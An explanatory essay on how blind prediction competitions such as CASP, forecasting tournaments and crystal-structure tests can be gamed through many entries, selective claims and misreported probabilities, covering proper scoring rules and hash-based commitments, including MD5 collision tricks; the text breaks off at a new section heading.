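# Gaming blind prediction competitions: many guesses, selective claims and the scoring rules that resist them

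## What a blind competition controls and what it leaves to the predictor

In a blind competition, predictors commit to their predictions before they can know the answers. Biologists run such competitions on protein shapes, intelligence agencies on elections and wars, and data-science companies on held-back data. The format is meant to stop anyone from succeeding by looking up the answers or adjusting a method until it reproduces them.

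However, blindness controls only when a prediction is made. The predictor still decides how many predictions to submit, which to talk about afterwards, which questions to answer, what probabilities to state, and how to use any feedback during the competition. Each of these decisions can raise the predictor's score or reputation without any gain in knowledge. Organisers have responded with bets, limits on entries, fixed rules for missing answers, and scoring formulas that reward honesty.

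### Why a prediction counts for more than a fitted explanation

Predictivism is the philosophical view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it (accommodation). The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

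The clearest case for prediction is a thought experiment in the philosopher Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). One person watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, reports the results, and predicts heads for the 100th. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, including heads for the 100th, and the first 99 match. Both have made the same claim about the 100 tosses, and the same 99 observations agree with it. Yet the people Maher talked to gave the first person's "heads" a probability of around 1/2 and the second person's a probability near 1.

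A random guesser has a probability of (1/2)^99, or about 1 in 6 × 10^29, of calling 99 coin tosses correctly. If a judge starts out thinking that one person in a billion has a reliable way of calling coins, then after 99 correct calls the odds in favour of a reliable method are roughly 6 × 10^20 to 1. Reciting 99 results that were already known would leave the judge's initial odds unchanged, because anyone can do it.

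One of Maher's assumptions is that the choice between the two set-ups carries no information about the last toss. This would be false if an experimenter tossed the coin in advance and staged the prediction version only when the 100th toss had landed tails. The second person's success on the first 99 tosses would then be followed by a guaranteed failure on the last. The example also has only one predictor with one sheet of paper. If 2^99 sheets were handed out, each with a different sequence for the first 99 tosses, one of them would be certain to match all 99.

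Other accounts attribute the advantage of prediction to the effect of fitting on a theory. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that real data contain errors, so a theory that fits every variation in them also fits the errors. Their argument builds on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who estimated a model's predictive accuracy as the log-likelihood of the data under its best-fitting version, minus the number of adjustable parameters. A judge who can see both models can apply that correction herself, and then it no longer matters which one predicted the data and which was fitted to them. Competition judges usually cannot see inside the models, so they have to rely on the record of predictions.

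Fitted evidence can still support a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces Colin Howson's counterexample of an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, finds that a certain fraction are black, and proposes that about the same fraction of the whole urn is black. The hypothesis came from the data, and the data support it very well. According to Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (2025), most philosophers now accept a weaker thesis, that successful prediction is a symptom of something else that is good about a theory, such as a reliable method behind it.

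A competition needs only the weak thesis, which is compatible with most of Keynes's objection. Keynes thought that a hypothesis should be judged by the grounds someone had for it, and that a mere guess gained nothing from being made early. That seems right, but judges rarely see a predictor's grounds, so they treat a run of correct blind predictions as evidence that the predictor has such grounds. This evidence is good as long as lucky guesses are rare, and much of the gaming of competitions consists of making them common.

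Astronomers knew about the drift of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but Dellsén notes that many people still count it as a prediction of general relativity because it seemingly played no role in constructing the theory. On this view, the question is whether the data shaped the theory, which outsiders can hardly ever establish. A blind competition instead enforces the date of the prediction, which outsiders can check, as a workable substitute.

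### How CASP keeps the answers hidden

The longest-running example is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and CASP asks participants to predict that shape from the chain's sequence. Methods for doing this had multiplied by the early 1990s, and Gu and Bourne, in *CASP and Other Community-Wide Assessments to Advance the Field of Structure Prediction*, trace the competition partly to users' concern about over-optimistic claims. In *Blindfold predictions* (online copy dated 2019), the biologist John Moult called for nearly finished but unpublished structures. For the first round, in 1994, the organisers collected 33 proteins, and 35 groups submitted over 100 predictions, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP1* page.

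CASP participants predict protein structures that a laboratory has already measured, or soon will, but has not yet published. Most of the rules are therefore about keeping those structures secret for a few weeks. For the 2026 round, the center's *Target Submission Instructions* forbid any public release before the prediction window closes, including in preprints, conference abstracts and pictures on web pages. Researchers who deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, can mark it as a CASP target, and the archive then withholds it, currently for eight weeks. Meanwhile, the organisers post the protein's sequence. According to the center's *Questions and Answers*, expert groups usually get two weeks to respond and fully automatic servers get 72 hours.

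Independent assessors then compare the submitted models with the measured structures. Under the rules in the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026), assessors may not compete in the parts they assess, and participants may not contact them directly. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the previous round's assessors also worked blind. At the end, the center publishes every prediction and the numerical results. Assessors apply the previous round's criteria where possible, but they may add new measures of accuracy that they think appropriate. This freedom makes the formula harder to game and gives assessors more discretion.

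Blind testing has produced results both for and against deep learning. In 2020 AlphaFold2, a deep-learning system from Google DeepMind, predicted many structures of single proteins about as accurately as experimental error allows. The experimental structures had not been published, so the system could not have been fitted to them. The 2024 round drew more than 128,000 submissions from 110 groups, on 101 targets. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best deep-learning results for RNA in that round were still no better than those of traditional methods, although some researchers had claimed that deep learning had solved RNA structure prediction too. The latest round, CASP17, ended with a meeting in Rome in late November 2026. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer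 Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, as Mao and Yang reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026).

### Forecasting tournaments and preregistration

In a forecasting tournament, nobody knows the answers yet, so the organisers mainly have to write questions that events will settle clearly. The best-known series began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had several university teams compete. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes how each team ran its own platform with the same set of questions, which had criteria fixed in advance and time horizons from a few weeks to several months. The topics ranged from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the pooling methods of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, were on the right side of 50/50 for 86.2% of all daily forecasts.

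Preregistration applies the same idea to a single study. Before seeing the data, a researcher deposits the hypotheses and analysis plan somewhere that records the date. In an older example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a study compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs, some were likely to look impressive by chance. A dated plan would have shown which pair the researchers had set out to test, but only if someone checked it.

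### The choices that blindness leaves open

A sealed answer and a deadline prevent fitting to the known result. They leave the predictor with these choices:

- How many entries to submit. An ignorant predictor, meaning one with no information about the outcomes, can send in many different answers so that one is likely to be right by chance. This is shotgun prediction. CASP accepts up to five models per team for an ordinary target, and one tally in *CASP17 in numbers* counts 25,945 submissions, of which 5,668 carried the designation "model 1".
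- Which entries to reveal. A predictor who made twenty forecasts in private can publicise the two that came true, which is selective claiming. CASP publishes everything. A newspaper columnist is under no such rule.
- Which questions to answer. Hard questions drag down an average, so it can pay to leave them out. The CASP16 assessors penalised groups for missed targets.
- What probabilities to state. A misreport is a stated probability that differs from what the predictor believes, chosen to improve a score or a rank. The temptation exists even in CASP, which asks modellers to estimate the accuracy of their own structures.
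- How to use feedback. If organisers publish scores while entries are still open, each score leaks a little about the answers. CASP holds its assessment back until the day before its conference.

A predictor can exploit every one of these choices without seeing the answers. This is hard to police because honest experts make the same choices for ordinary reasons. A group may submit five models because two folds look equally plausible, or skip a target because it ran out of time, and to an outsider its record looks much like that of a group gaming the competition. At least for the stated probabilities, there is a mathematically proven defence.

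### What a scoring rule guarantees

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. If p is the stated probability of an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier score is (p − y)^2. Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. It is a loss, so lower is better. A forecast that was certain and right scores 0, one that was certain and wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every score. The logarithmic score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Higher is better, the maximum is 0, and a forecast that gave probability 0 to the actual outcome scores minus infinity.

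Now suppose that a predictor believes the event has probability q but reports p. By the predictor's own lights, the expected Brier loss is

E[(p − y)^2] = q(1 − p)^2 + (1 − q)p^2

= p^2 − 2pq + q

= (p − q)^2 + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so the predictor's report cannot change it. The other term, (p − q)^2, is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the predictor minimises the expected loss by honestly reporting q. Any other report p raises the expected loss by exactly (p − q)^2.

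Someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if they report that probability honestly. Reporting either 90% or 50% raises the expected loss to 0.25, because both reports are 0.2 away from the belief.

A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper, which *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) defines as giving the truthful report a better expected score than any other report. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes the same misreport differently. Reporting p when you believe q increases the expected loss by q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), or about 0.15 for reporting 90% when you believe 70%. The two rules differ sharply near certainty. Reporting 100% when you believe 99% increases the expected Brier loss by 0.0001, but makes the expected logarithmic loss infinite.

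The Brier penalty is also very small for forecasts close to what the forecaster believes. Shading a forecast by five percentage points worsens the expected score by 0.0025, so a small outside incentive can outweigh the penalty.

The guarantee holds only if the predictor's reward is the score itself, every question counts, and the report does not affect the outcome.

On the first point, Witkowski and colleagues observe that truthful reporting is optimal when a competition pays each forecaster according to her score, but that most real competitions rank forecasters and reward those at the top. A forecaster who wants to come first maximises her chance of having the best score, which the algebra above does not cover.

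The second condition matters because the proof concerns one question at a time. It carries over to a fixed list, since minimising each term minimises the sum. But the honest loss q(1 − q) varies between questions, from 0.25 for a coin toss to 0.0475 for something the predictor is 95% sure of. If skipping carries no penalty, a predictor can improve its average by answering only the easy questions, even if it states every probability sincerely.

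Third, the proof treats q as a fixed number while p varies. A forecaster with a large following who announces that a bank will fail may help cause the failure, and will then score well for predicting it. Dellsén raises a related worry about science, that a researcher who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to manipulate or fabricate the data that will test it. CASP reduces that risk by taking its answers from the laboratories that measured the structures, but even there predictions can influence the answers, though harmlessly. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that in the 2024 round the assessor for cryo-electron microscopy compared the computed models and the measured structures with the raw experimental maps, and could then suggest possible improvements to three of the measured structures.

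## Submitting many predictions to the same question

Of the choices that blindness leaves open, the number of entries is the easiest to put into figures.

### The chance of at least one hit

Suppose that each try has probability p of being right, and that the tries are independent. All k of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 23% for five tries, 51% for 14, and more than 99% for 100.

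Suppose a judge is trying to tell an expert who is always right from an ignorant predictor. If each has one try, the expert is 20 times as likely to get a hit, so a hit multiplies the judge's odds in favor of the expert by 20. If the predictor had five tries, getting at least one hit multiplies the odds by only 4.4 (1/0.226). With 100 tries the factor is 1.006, so a hit is almost no evidence of expertise. A judge who doesn't know about the other 99 tries will still apply the factor of 20.

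A shotgun predictor can improve on these figures by making its entries differ, because independent guesses sometimes repeat each other and a repeat is wasted. If a question has 20 equally likely answers, 20 independent guesses include the right one 64% of the time, while 20 different guesses always include it. With five guesses the gain is small (25% instead of 23%), but it grows as the entries cover more of the possibilities.

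The same thing happens when an entry is a whole answer sheet. Suppose a predictor answers ten yes/no questions by tossing a coin. One sheet averages five correct answers. If the predictor tosses the coin again to fill in a second sheet, the better of the two averages 5.9. If the predictor instead reverses every answer on the first sheet, the better of the two averages 6.2 and never falls below five, because the two scores always add up to ten.

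Most scientific competitions grade answers on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong. If k equally good entries have independent, normally distributed scores, the expected best score is above the mean by 0.56 standard deviations for k = 2, 0.85 for k = 3, 1.16 for k = 5 and 2.5 for k = 100. Going from five entries to 100 therefore only about doubles the advantage.

If every pair of scores has correlation r, the bonus is multiplied by √(1 − r). For five variations on one idea, with a correlation of 0.75, the bonus is 0.58 standard deviations, half the bonus for five independent entries. Entries built to disagree can have a larger bonus than independent ones. The lowest correlation that five scores can all share is −0.25, which raises the bonus from 1.16 to 1.30 standard deviations.

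### The limits in use

Competitions in neighbouring sciences have set very different limits. In SAMPL8, a blind challenge for drug-design software, entrants predicted how strongly certain small molecules bind to a larger "host" molecule. *An overview of the SAMPL8 host–guest binding challenge* (Amezcua, Setiadi and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules. In CASMI 2016, entrants had to identify which compound had produced a given mass spectrum, a kind of chemical fingerprint. *Critical Assessment of Small Molecule Identification 2016* (Schymanski, Ruttkies and colleagues, 2017) describes that contest. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC) runs blind tests on how molecules pack together into crystals, and its *Rules and Entry Information* gives the rules for the seventh test.

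| Competition | What a predictor may submit | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| CASP | Up to five models per target, one of them numbered first | In 2024, the best of the five in one ranking and the first model in another |
| SAMPL8 | Any number of complete sets of predictions | The one set marked "ranked" |
| CASMI 2016 | Up to three complete sets per approach and category | The participant's best complete set |
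| Crystal tests 1 to 5 (1999–2010) | Three structures per target | Whether one of the three is right |
| Crystal test 6 (2014–15) | A ranked list of up to 100 structures, and optionally a second list | Whether the real structure appears, and how high |
| Crystal test 7, first phase (2020–21) | Up to 1,500 structures for most targets | Whether the real structure appears |
| Crystal test 7, second phase (2021–22) | A ranking of 100 or 500 structures supplied by the organisers | How high the real structures come |

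On the Protein Structure Prediction Center's figures, CASP17 teams used nearly all of their allowance, with about 4.6 submissions for every model numbered first.

SAMPL8 accepted more predictions because its organisers hoped participants would send several versions of a method that differed in a single setting, to show how much that setting mattered. Amezcua and colleagues list 34 sets of predictions for one host, counting the organisers' own reference calculations. Fourteen cite the same methods paper, and only two of those competed. The other twelve were experiments and could not improve anyone's ranking.

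CASMI's rule lets a participant benefit from the best of three entries, but luck adds little to the score because Schymanski and colleagues took the best complete set, not the best answer to each question. Luck on single questions largely cancels out over a long list. If the scores on n questions vary independently, choosing the best of three complete sets raises the average score per question by 0.85/√n standard deviations. In the automated categories n was 208, so the bonus was about 0.06 standard deviations. Picking the best of three answers separately for each question would have given the full 0.85. CASP's best-of-five ranking picks separately for each target, so its five entries raise a participant's score far more than CASMI's three do.

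### Why the crystal tests moved to longer lists

The organisers of the crystal tests had chemical reasons for raising the number of guesses from three to 1,500, although the change seems to allow shotgun prediction. Many molecules can crystallise in more than one form, called polymorphs, and different forms of a drug can dissolve at different rates. One target in the sixth test, a former drug candidate, had five known forms, so three entries could not have covered them all. Reilly, Cooper and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Report on the sixth blind test of organic crystal structure prediction methods* that researchers had stopped looking for "the" crystal structure of a molecule and were mapping the range of plausible ones.

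The three-structure limit also hid information. Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* that participants in the early tests may have generated the right structure but not submitted it. In the companion paper on ranking, which has the same main title, Hunnisett, Francia and colleagues (2024) add that some participants chose their final three partly by "chemical intuition".

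Choosing among the candidates is hard because their energies are so close. The energies of two forms of the same molecule typically differ by 1 to 2 kilojoules per mole, according to the ranking paper, while the standard quantum-mechanical methods have errors of about 3. In the sixth test, one group ranked a real form of the drug candidate 85th. A second group recalculated the energies of the same structures, which moved that form up to 14th, and then to second when the calculation included the effects of heat.

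A hit in a long list is still evidence that the search works, and its strength depends on the number of possible answers. Crystal prediction programs sift through millions of candidates. If there were a million distinct possibilities, a random list of 1,500 would have a 0.15% chance of containing the correct one, so a hit would be strong evidence. The real chance is higher because even a crude energy calculation rules out most of the million. But the results suggest that hits are hard to get. In the sixth test, 36 of 70 attempts contained the real structure somewhere in a list of up to 100. For a salt that crystallised with water, only one of eight attempts did.

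Such a hit does not show that the predictor knew which of its candidates was right. The ranks recorded in the sixth test varied widely. Three of the twelve attempts at the largest molecule found its structure, and all three ranked it first in at least one of their lists. For one form of the drug candidate, the best rank anyone achieved was 23rd. A pharmaceutical company that wants to know which forms might turn up later could use either result, but someone who needs a single answer could use only the result for the largest molecule.

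### Generating the answer and recognising it in CASP16

The same comparison is possible in CASP because each team marks one of its five models as its first choice. After the 2024 round, Yuan and colleagues ranked the groups both ways on single protein chains (monomers). When they counted each group's best model, three teams from Jianyi Yang's laboratory and two MULTICOM teams led the main phase. The Yang laboratory still led when they counted only first models, but the AlphaFold 3 server rose to second place and was not statistically worse than the leader. Google DeepMind did not take part, so an academic group submitted the output of the company's public web server for AlphaFold 3, the successor to the system that did so well in 2020.

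Yuan and colleagues attribute the server's rise to better judgement of its own models, and it did have the best scores for estimating their accuracy. But the arithmetic above could also explain the rise. Five models from one program, run without much variation, probably resemble each other, so the server would have gained little from the best-of-five rule and lost little when the assessors dropped it. Both explanations may be partly right, and the two rankings alone are not enough to separate them.

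A more direct test is how often a group's first model was the best of its five. Random choice would be right 20% of the time, and on monomers many leading groups did only slightly better. The group PEZYFoldings was better than the winners at picking its best model, succeeding on 30 of 74 scored units, where random choice would average about 15. It was not among the overall leaders because its models were less good than theirs.

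*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports how often groups ranked their best model first when predicting complexes, in which several chains fit together. AlphaFold 3 did so 25% of the time, most of the top groups less than 40%, and PEZYFoldings 58%. The main phase had 40 targets. If AlphaFold 3 entered five models for each, it succeeded on ten targets, where random choice would average eight and would reach ten or more about one time in four. The measure is rough because it counts choosing a nearly equal model as a failure, the same as choosing a very bad one. Still, the first-model ranking also suggests that groups had trouble identifying their best models. MULTICOM teams took four of the top five places in the main phase when groups were ranked on their best models, but there were no statistically significant differences among the top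 20 groups on first models.

The assessors' own experiment with antibodies most clearly separates generating a good model from picking it out. Zhang and colleagues used AlphaFold 3 to generate 5,000 models for each of eight antibody targets. For five of the eight, the pool contained a decent model of how the antibody binds its target. They then used the program's confidence score to pick one model per target, and only two of the eight picks were decent. Picking the best models with an answer key therefore makes the program appear able to solve five of these problems, when a biologist without the key would get two.

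### Where five guesses cover most of the answers

Five random guesses at the shape of a long protein are harmless because the number of possible shapes is astronomical. But in 2024, CASP added a round with few possible answers, in which groups had to predict how many copies of each protein a complex contains (its stoichiometry). Many groups gave different answers across their five models, so Zhang and colleagues counted only the first. The top groups' first models were right on more than 70% of the targets.

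The published target list shows that a best-of-five rule would have worked badly here. Nine of the 28 complexes consisted of two, three, four or six copies of one protein, so a predictor who guessed every number from two to six would have got all nine right. Of the other 19 complexes, which contained different proteins, nine had one copy of each and five had two copies of each. A predictor who submitted these guesses would have had a correct answer among their five entries for 23 of the 28 targets, or 82%, without looking at any protein sequences.

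Knowledge of similar structures sometimes made predictions worse. Many groups got two of the simplest complexes wrong because a similar complex in the public archive has two copies of each protein, while these two had only one.

### Several teams from one laboratory

CASP's limits apply to each team, but a laboratory can field more than one team. The top three monomer teams in 2024 all came from the Yang laboratory. Four teams with five models each have 20 entries, compared with five for a single team. If each entry has a 5% chance of a hit, the larger number raises the chance of at least one hit from 23% to 64%. The expected best score also rises, from 1.16 to 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.

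A laboratory can have good reasons to enter twice. One ran both an automatic server, ClusPro, and a human team, kozakovvajda. On the eight antibody targets, the server's first models reached acceptable accuracy three times and the human team's five times. The comparison gives some indication of how much the human work helped, although the sample is very small.

Extra draws also don't explain MULTICOM's four places in the top five. If all 87 groups in the main phase had been equally good and independent, four particular teams would have taken four of the top five places about once in 445,000 competitions. But teams that share methods are not independent, so a good or bad run of targets raises or lowers their scores together. The four places are therefore roughly one piece of evidence that this laboratory's approach works well, not four.

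The obvious remedy is to apply the limit to each laboratory and have it name its competing team in advance. Organisers would then have to decide where one laboratory ends and another begins, which is hard when former students and collaborators share code. Even under SAMPL8's rule of one ranked entry per participant, two ranked entries cited the same methods paper. Per-account limits have the same weakness. During CASP16, the AlphaFold 3 server allowed each account 20 jobs a day, but Yuan and colleagues note that predictors could get more by registering more accounts.

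### Caps, designated entries and penalties

A cap on entries works if the permitted guesses cover only a small part of the possible answers, so it should depend on the question. CASP allows five guesses on every question, which is too many for stoichiometry. It is also reasonable to base the cap on how many candidates a user would be able to check. A drug company can run many crystallisation experiments, so a fairly long list is useful to it, whereas a biologist planning one experiment needs one model. The cap has to be tighter if predictors see scores between entries, since they can then learn from each guess.

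A cap also doesn't limit how many candidates a predictor generates in private. Top CASP16 groups produced thousands of models and submitted five. Zhang and colleagues worry that CASP is becoming a contest of computational scale. A group still has to pick its five without knowing the answer, so this isn't shotgun prediction, but it favours whoever has the most computers.

If each group must designate one entry in advance for the ranking, extra entries bring no bonus, and organisers can still study them. The rule needs a default for people who forget to choose; the CASP16 monomer assessors took the lowest-numbered model. Designation also loses some information. A group that considers two folds equally likely has to pick one at random, so its score on that target depends partly on luck, though this mostly evens out over 40 or 70 targets. For a competition that wants a single ranking of who can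 be trusted, designating one entry seems the best of the simple rules, with the best-of-five result published beside it as a measure of what the method can generate.

The alternative is to charge for each extra candidate. Suppose a hit earns 1 point and every candidate costs c. Adding a candidate then pays only if it raises the chance of a hit by more than c. With N equally likely answers and c = 1/N, an ignorant predictor who submits k different answers expects k/N − k/N = 0, however many it submits. This amounts to subtracting the share of the possibilities covered:

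score = (1 if any candidate is right, otherwise 0) − share covered.

Someone who covers five of 20 answers scores 0.75 with probability 1/4 and −0.25 with probability 3/4, which averages to zero. One lucky hit still looks impressive, so the penalty needs a good number of questions to do its work. (Making the predictor split a fixed stake among its entries has a similar effect.)

Counting all answers equally leaves a loophole when some are more common than others. "One copy of each" is a frequent stoichiometry, for example, and a predictor could gain an advantage by knowing only that. To prevent this, organisers can weight each answer by a reference forecast when they measure the share of answers a predictor has covered. The forecast could be how often each stoichiometry occurs among known complexes. The penalty is harder to justify for crystals, because nobody has a complete list of possible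 structures and an unobserved structure may be one that no one has made yet.

CASP16 did use a penalty of this kind to prevent a less obvious way of submitting extra guesses. In the round with unknown stoichiometry, a group could have packed several arrangements of the same two proteins into a single model. The standard software would have matched the real complex to the best arrangement and ignored the rest. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the match in both directions, from the real complex to the model and from the model to the real complex, and kept the lower score. If a model contains five arrangements of equal size and only one is right, it scores perfectly in the first direction but about one fifth in the second, assuming the wrong ones earn nothing.

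Organisers can also supply the candidates themselves. In the second phase of the seventh crystal test, CCDC gave everyone the same list of 100 or 500 structures, including decoys, and asked them to rank it. CASMI also supplied the candidates. If a predictor gave several of them the same score, each received the average of the ranks they shared, so a tie among 1,000 candidates earned rank 500.5 rather than first place. Both CASP16 assessment papers recommend that a future round have groups choose five models from a fixed pool. With a fixed pool, groups can't add candidates by sampling privately, and the success rate of random choice is easy to calculate. The drawback is that CCDC and CASMI guaranteed that the right answer was on the list, and someone predicting a new structure has no such guarantee.

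## Revealing only the predictions that came true

A limit on entries works only if the organisers see every entry. Outside a competition, a predictor can make any number of predictions and tell people only about the ones that succeeded.

### The stock-tip fraud

A fraudster picks a share and writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that its price will rise over the next week and the other half that it will fall. A week later he drops the 512 people who got the wrong prediction and writes to the rest, again telling half "up" and half "down". He repeats this each week. After ten weeks and 2,046 letters, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row, and he offers to manage her savings.

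A larger version in The Economist's *False hope* (2015) starts with 100,000 emails and leaves about 98 people convinced. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, in *Betting On Math*, could find no evidence that anyone had ever carried out the fraud. The closest case he found was a 2008 television show in which the magician Derren Brown sent horse-racing picks to thousands of Britons, until one of them believed Brown had a foolproof system. Brown explained the trick at the end of the show.

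The recipient could confirm from the postmarks that the fraudster made every prediction before the price moved, but she doesn't know how many predictions he made. A fraudster who writes to 1,024 people leaves one person with a perfect set of ten letters, and so does an infallible stock-picker who writes to only one person. If the two were equally common, half of the people holding perfect sets would be dealing with a fraudster. Fraudsters are presumably much more common. Ten correct calls would favour an infallible stock-picker over a fraudster by 1,024 to 1 only if the stock-picker wrote to as many people as the fraudster did.

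Fund companies legally do something similar. They start several mutual funds in private, open the successful ones to the public and close the others. *Mutual Fund Incubation*, by Evans (2010), found that funds in this private phase beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk, and that the advantage disappeared once the public could invest. Luck may not explain the whole drop because, according to *Star Creation*, some companies subsidise their funds only during the private phase. Evans could remove the bias this selection creates in fund data by filtering on a fund's age or the date it got its ticker symbol, without knowing how many funds failed. Developers of AI models can similarly select among private test results.

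### Fixing a hidden prediction with a hash

Some predictors have good reasons to keep a prediction secret until the event: a public forecast might influence voters or markets, and rivals could copy it. A commitment lets a predictor show later what it predicted without revealing it now. Commitments rely on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Anyone with the file can compute the code, and changing a single letter in the file changes the code completely.

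1. The predictor writes the prediction in a file, precisely enough that nobody can later dispute whether it came true.
2. It adds a long string of random characters to the file.
3. It computes the hash and publishes it in a place that records the date and that it cannot alter afterwards, such as a newspaper.
4. After the event it publishes the file, including the random characters. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

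The random characters prevent readers from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only the name of an election winner, a reader could hash every candidate's name and see which code matched. With 128 random bits in the file, the reader would have to try up to 3 × 10^38 possibilities for each name.

A good hash function makes a commitment binding, which means that the predictor can open the hash to only one prediction. For a success to count as evidence of skill, the public also needs to know about every commitment the predictor made. A hash function can't ensure this, because a hash contains no information about what other hashes the predictor has published.

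### Twelve election winners with one hash

In November 2007 the cryptographers Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the winner of the next year's US presidential election. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (2007), they published a hash of their prediction, computed with the then widely used function MD5. They had prepared twelve PDF files with that same hash, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton. After the election they could have published only the correct file, but they explained the trick in the same announcement.

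A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash. Xiaoyun Wang and her co-authors showed in 2004 how to find collisions in MD5, but the colliding data looked like random characters. Stevens and colleagues improved the method so that they could take any two documents and add bits to each until the hashes matched. They hid these bits in an invisible image inside each PDF. Joining twelve files took eleven collisions, just as a knockout tournament with twelve players takes eleven matches. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and an ordinary PC. The cryptographers started with eight files and added four more, including one for Al Gore, after the announcement of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize.

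Examining the published file would not have exposed the trick, because each file named one candidate and contained no trace of the other eleven. But the twelve files had different hashes under another hash function, SHA-1. If the cryptographers had also been required to publish a SHA-1 hash, they would have had to choose one file. In general, publishing hashes from two functions is at least as binding as publishing only the stronger one, because a cheat needs files that have the same hash under both.

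### Writing the prediction after the event

The twelve files would have been useless if none of them had named the winner of the election. *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006) had already described a more powerful attack, in which the cheat publishes a hash first and writes the prediction after the event. In the paper's example, "Nostradamus" places a newspaper advertisement with the hash of a file that supposedly contains the year's closing prices of all the shares in the S&P 500. After the year ends, he publishes a file that starts with the exact prices, continues with vague prophecies, and matches the hash.

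The attack works because MD5 and many other hash functions process a file block by block. Each block changes an intermediate value, and the value after the last block is the hash. The cheat first builds a huge set of intermediate values, each with a known series of blocks that leads to the same final hash. He then publishes that hash. Once he knows the outcome, he writes it at the start of a file and tries one possible next block after another until one produces an intermediate value in the set. Finally, he adds the known blocks that lead from there to the published hash.

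A wider funnel is easier to hit but takes longer to build. If the hash has n bits and the funnel has 2^k starting values, hitting the funnel takes about 2^(n − k) attempts, and building it takes about 2^(n/2 + k/2 + 2). The two stages take equal work when k = (n − 5)/3. For MD5, which has 128 bits, k is 41 and the total is around 2^87 steps. That is an enormous amount of computing, but a direct search for a matching file would take 2^128 steps, about two trillion times as many. For SHA-256, which has 256 bits, Kelsey and Kohno estimate 2^172 steps, which is far out of reach.

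The cheat can make the additional blocks readable by filling them with a story about consulting a crystal ball and varying the wording until it produces the required hash.

A list of yes/no predictions is much easier to fake. Kelsey and Kohno imagine a cheat predicting which celebrities will marry during the year. For each name, he finds a "yes" sentence and a "no" sentence that produce the same intermediate hash value, and later shows whichever turned out to be true. With 50 names he needs only 50 collisions, which give him about 10^15 answer sheets with the same final hash. He could use the same method to reveal a perfect answer sheet in any forecasting tournament with 50 yes/no questions.

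A predictor should therefore use a hash function with no known way to find collisions. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but they said the new US post-quantum standards were unaffected. One of those standards is a signature scheme built entirely from SHA-2 or SHA-3 hash functions, so SHA-2 and SHA-3 still seem reasonable choices.

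### Many sound hashes

Without breaking the hash function, a cheat can write twelve files that name different election winners, publish their hashes under different names, and reveal only the file that turned out to be right. Each hash is binding and has a genuine date, and because hashes look like random characters, nobody can tell from them that all twelve concern the same election. He can adapt the stock-tip fraud in the same way, with 1,024 hashes in place of 2,046 letters, and a laptop can compute them in less than a second.

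A public ledger at least shows how many commitments there are. Anthropic keeps one for security flaws that its AI models find in open-source software. The flaws have to stay secret while programmers repair them, so Anthropic (2026) publishes a hash for each finding and reveals the details later. The ledger had 7,349 entries at the beginning of November 2026. If the company withdraws an entry, its hash and date stay on the page, marked as withdrawn. These entries are claims about existing software, not predictions, but the company could still be selective about them.

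The ledger has two weaknesses as evidence. Its dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or posted the hash, so an outsider needs an independent copy of the page to rely on a date. The ledger also covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, while its models had produced 37,966 candidates.

In April 2026, the essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" of one of these models' successes, and didn't know how often it had flagged sound code by mistake. Anthropic has since published a partial answer. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% of them. But they had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and the company was giving priority to severe flaws, so the proportion of real flaws among the rest could be quite different.

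### Surplus preregistrations

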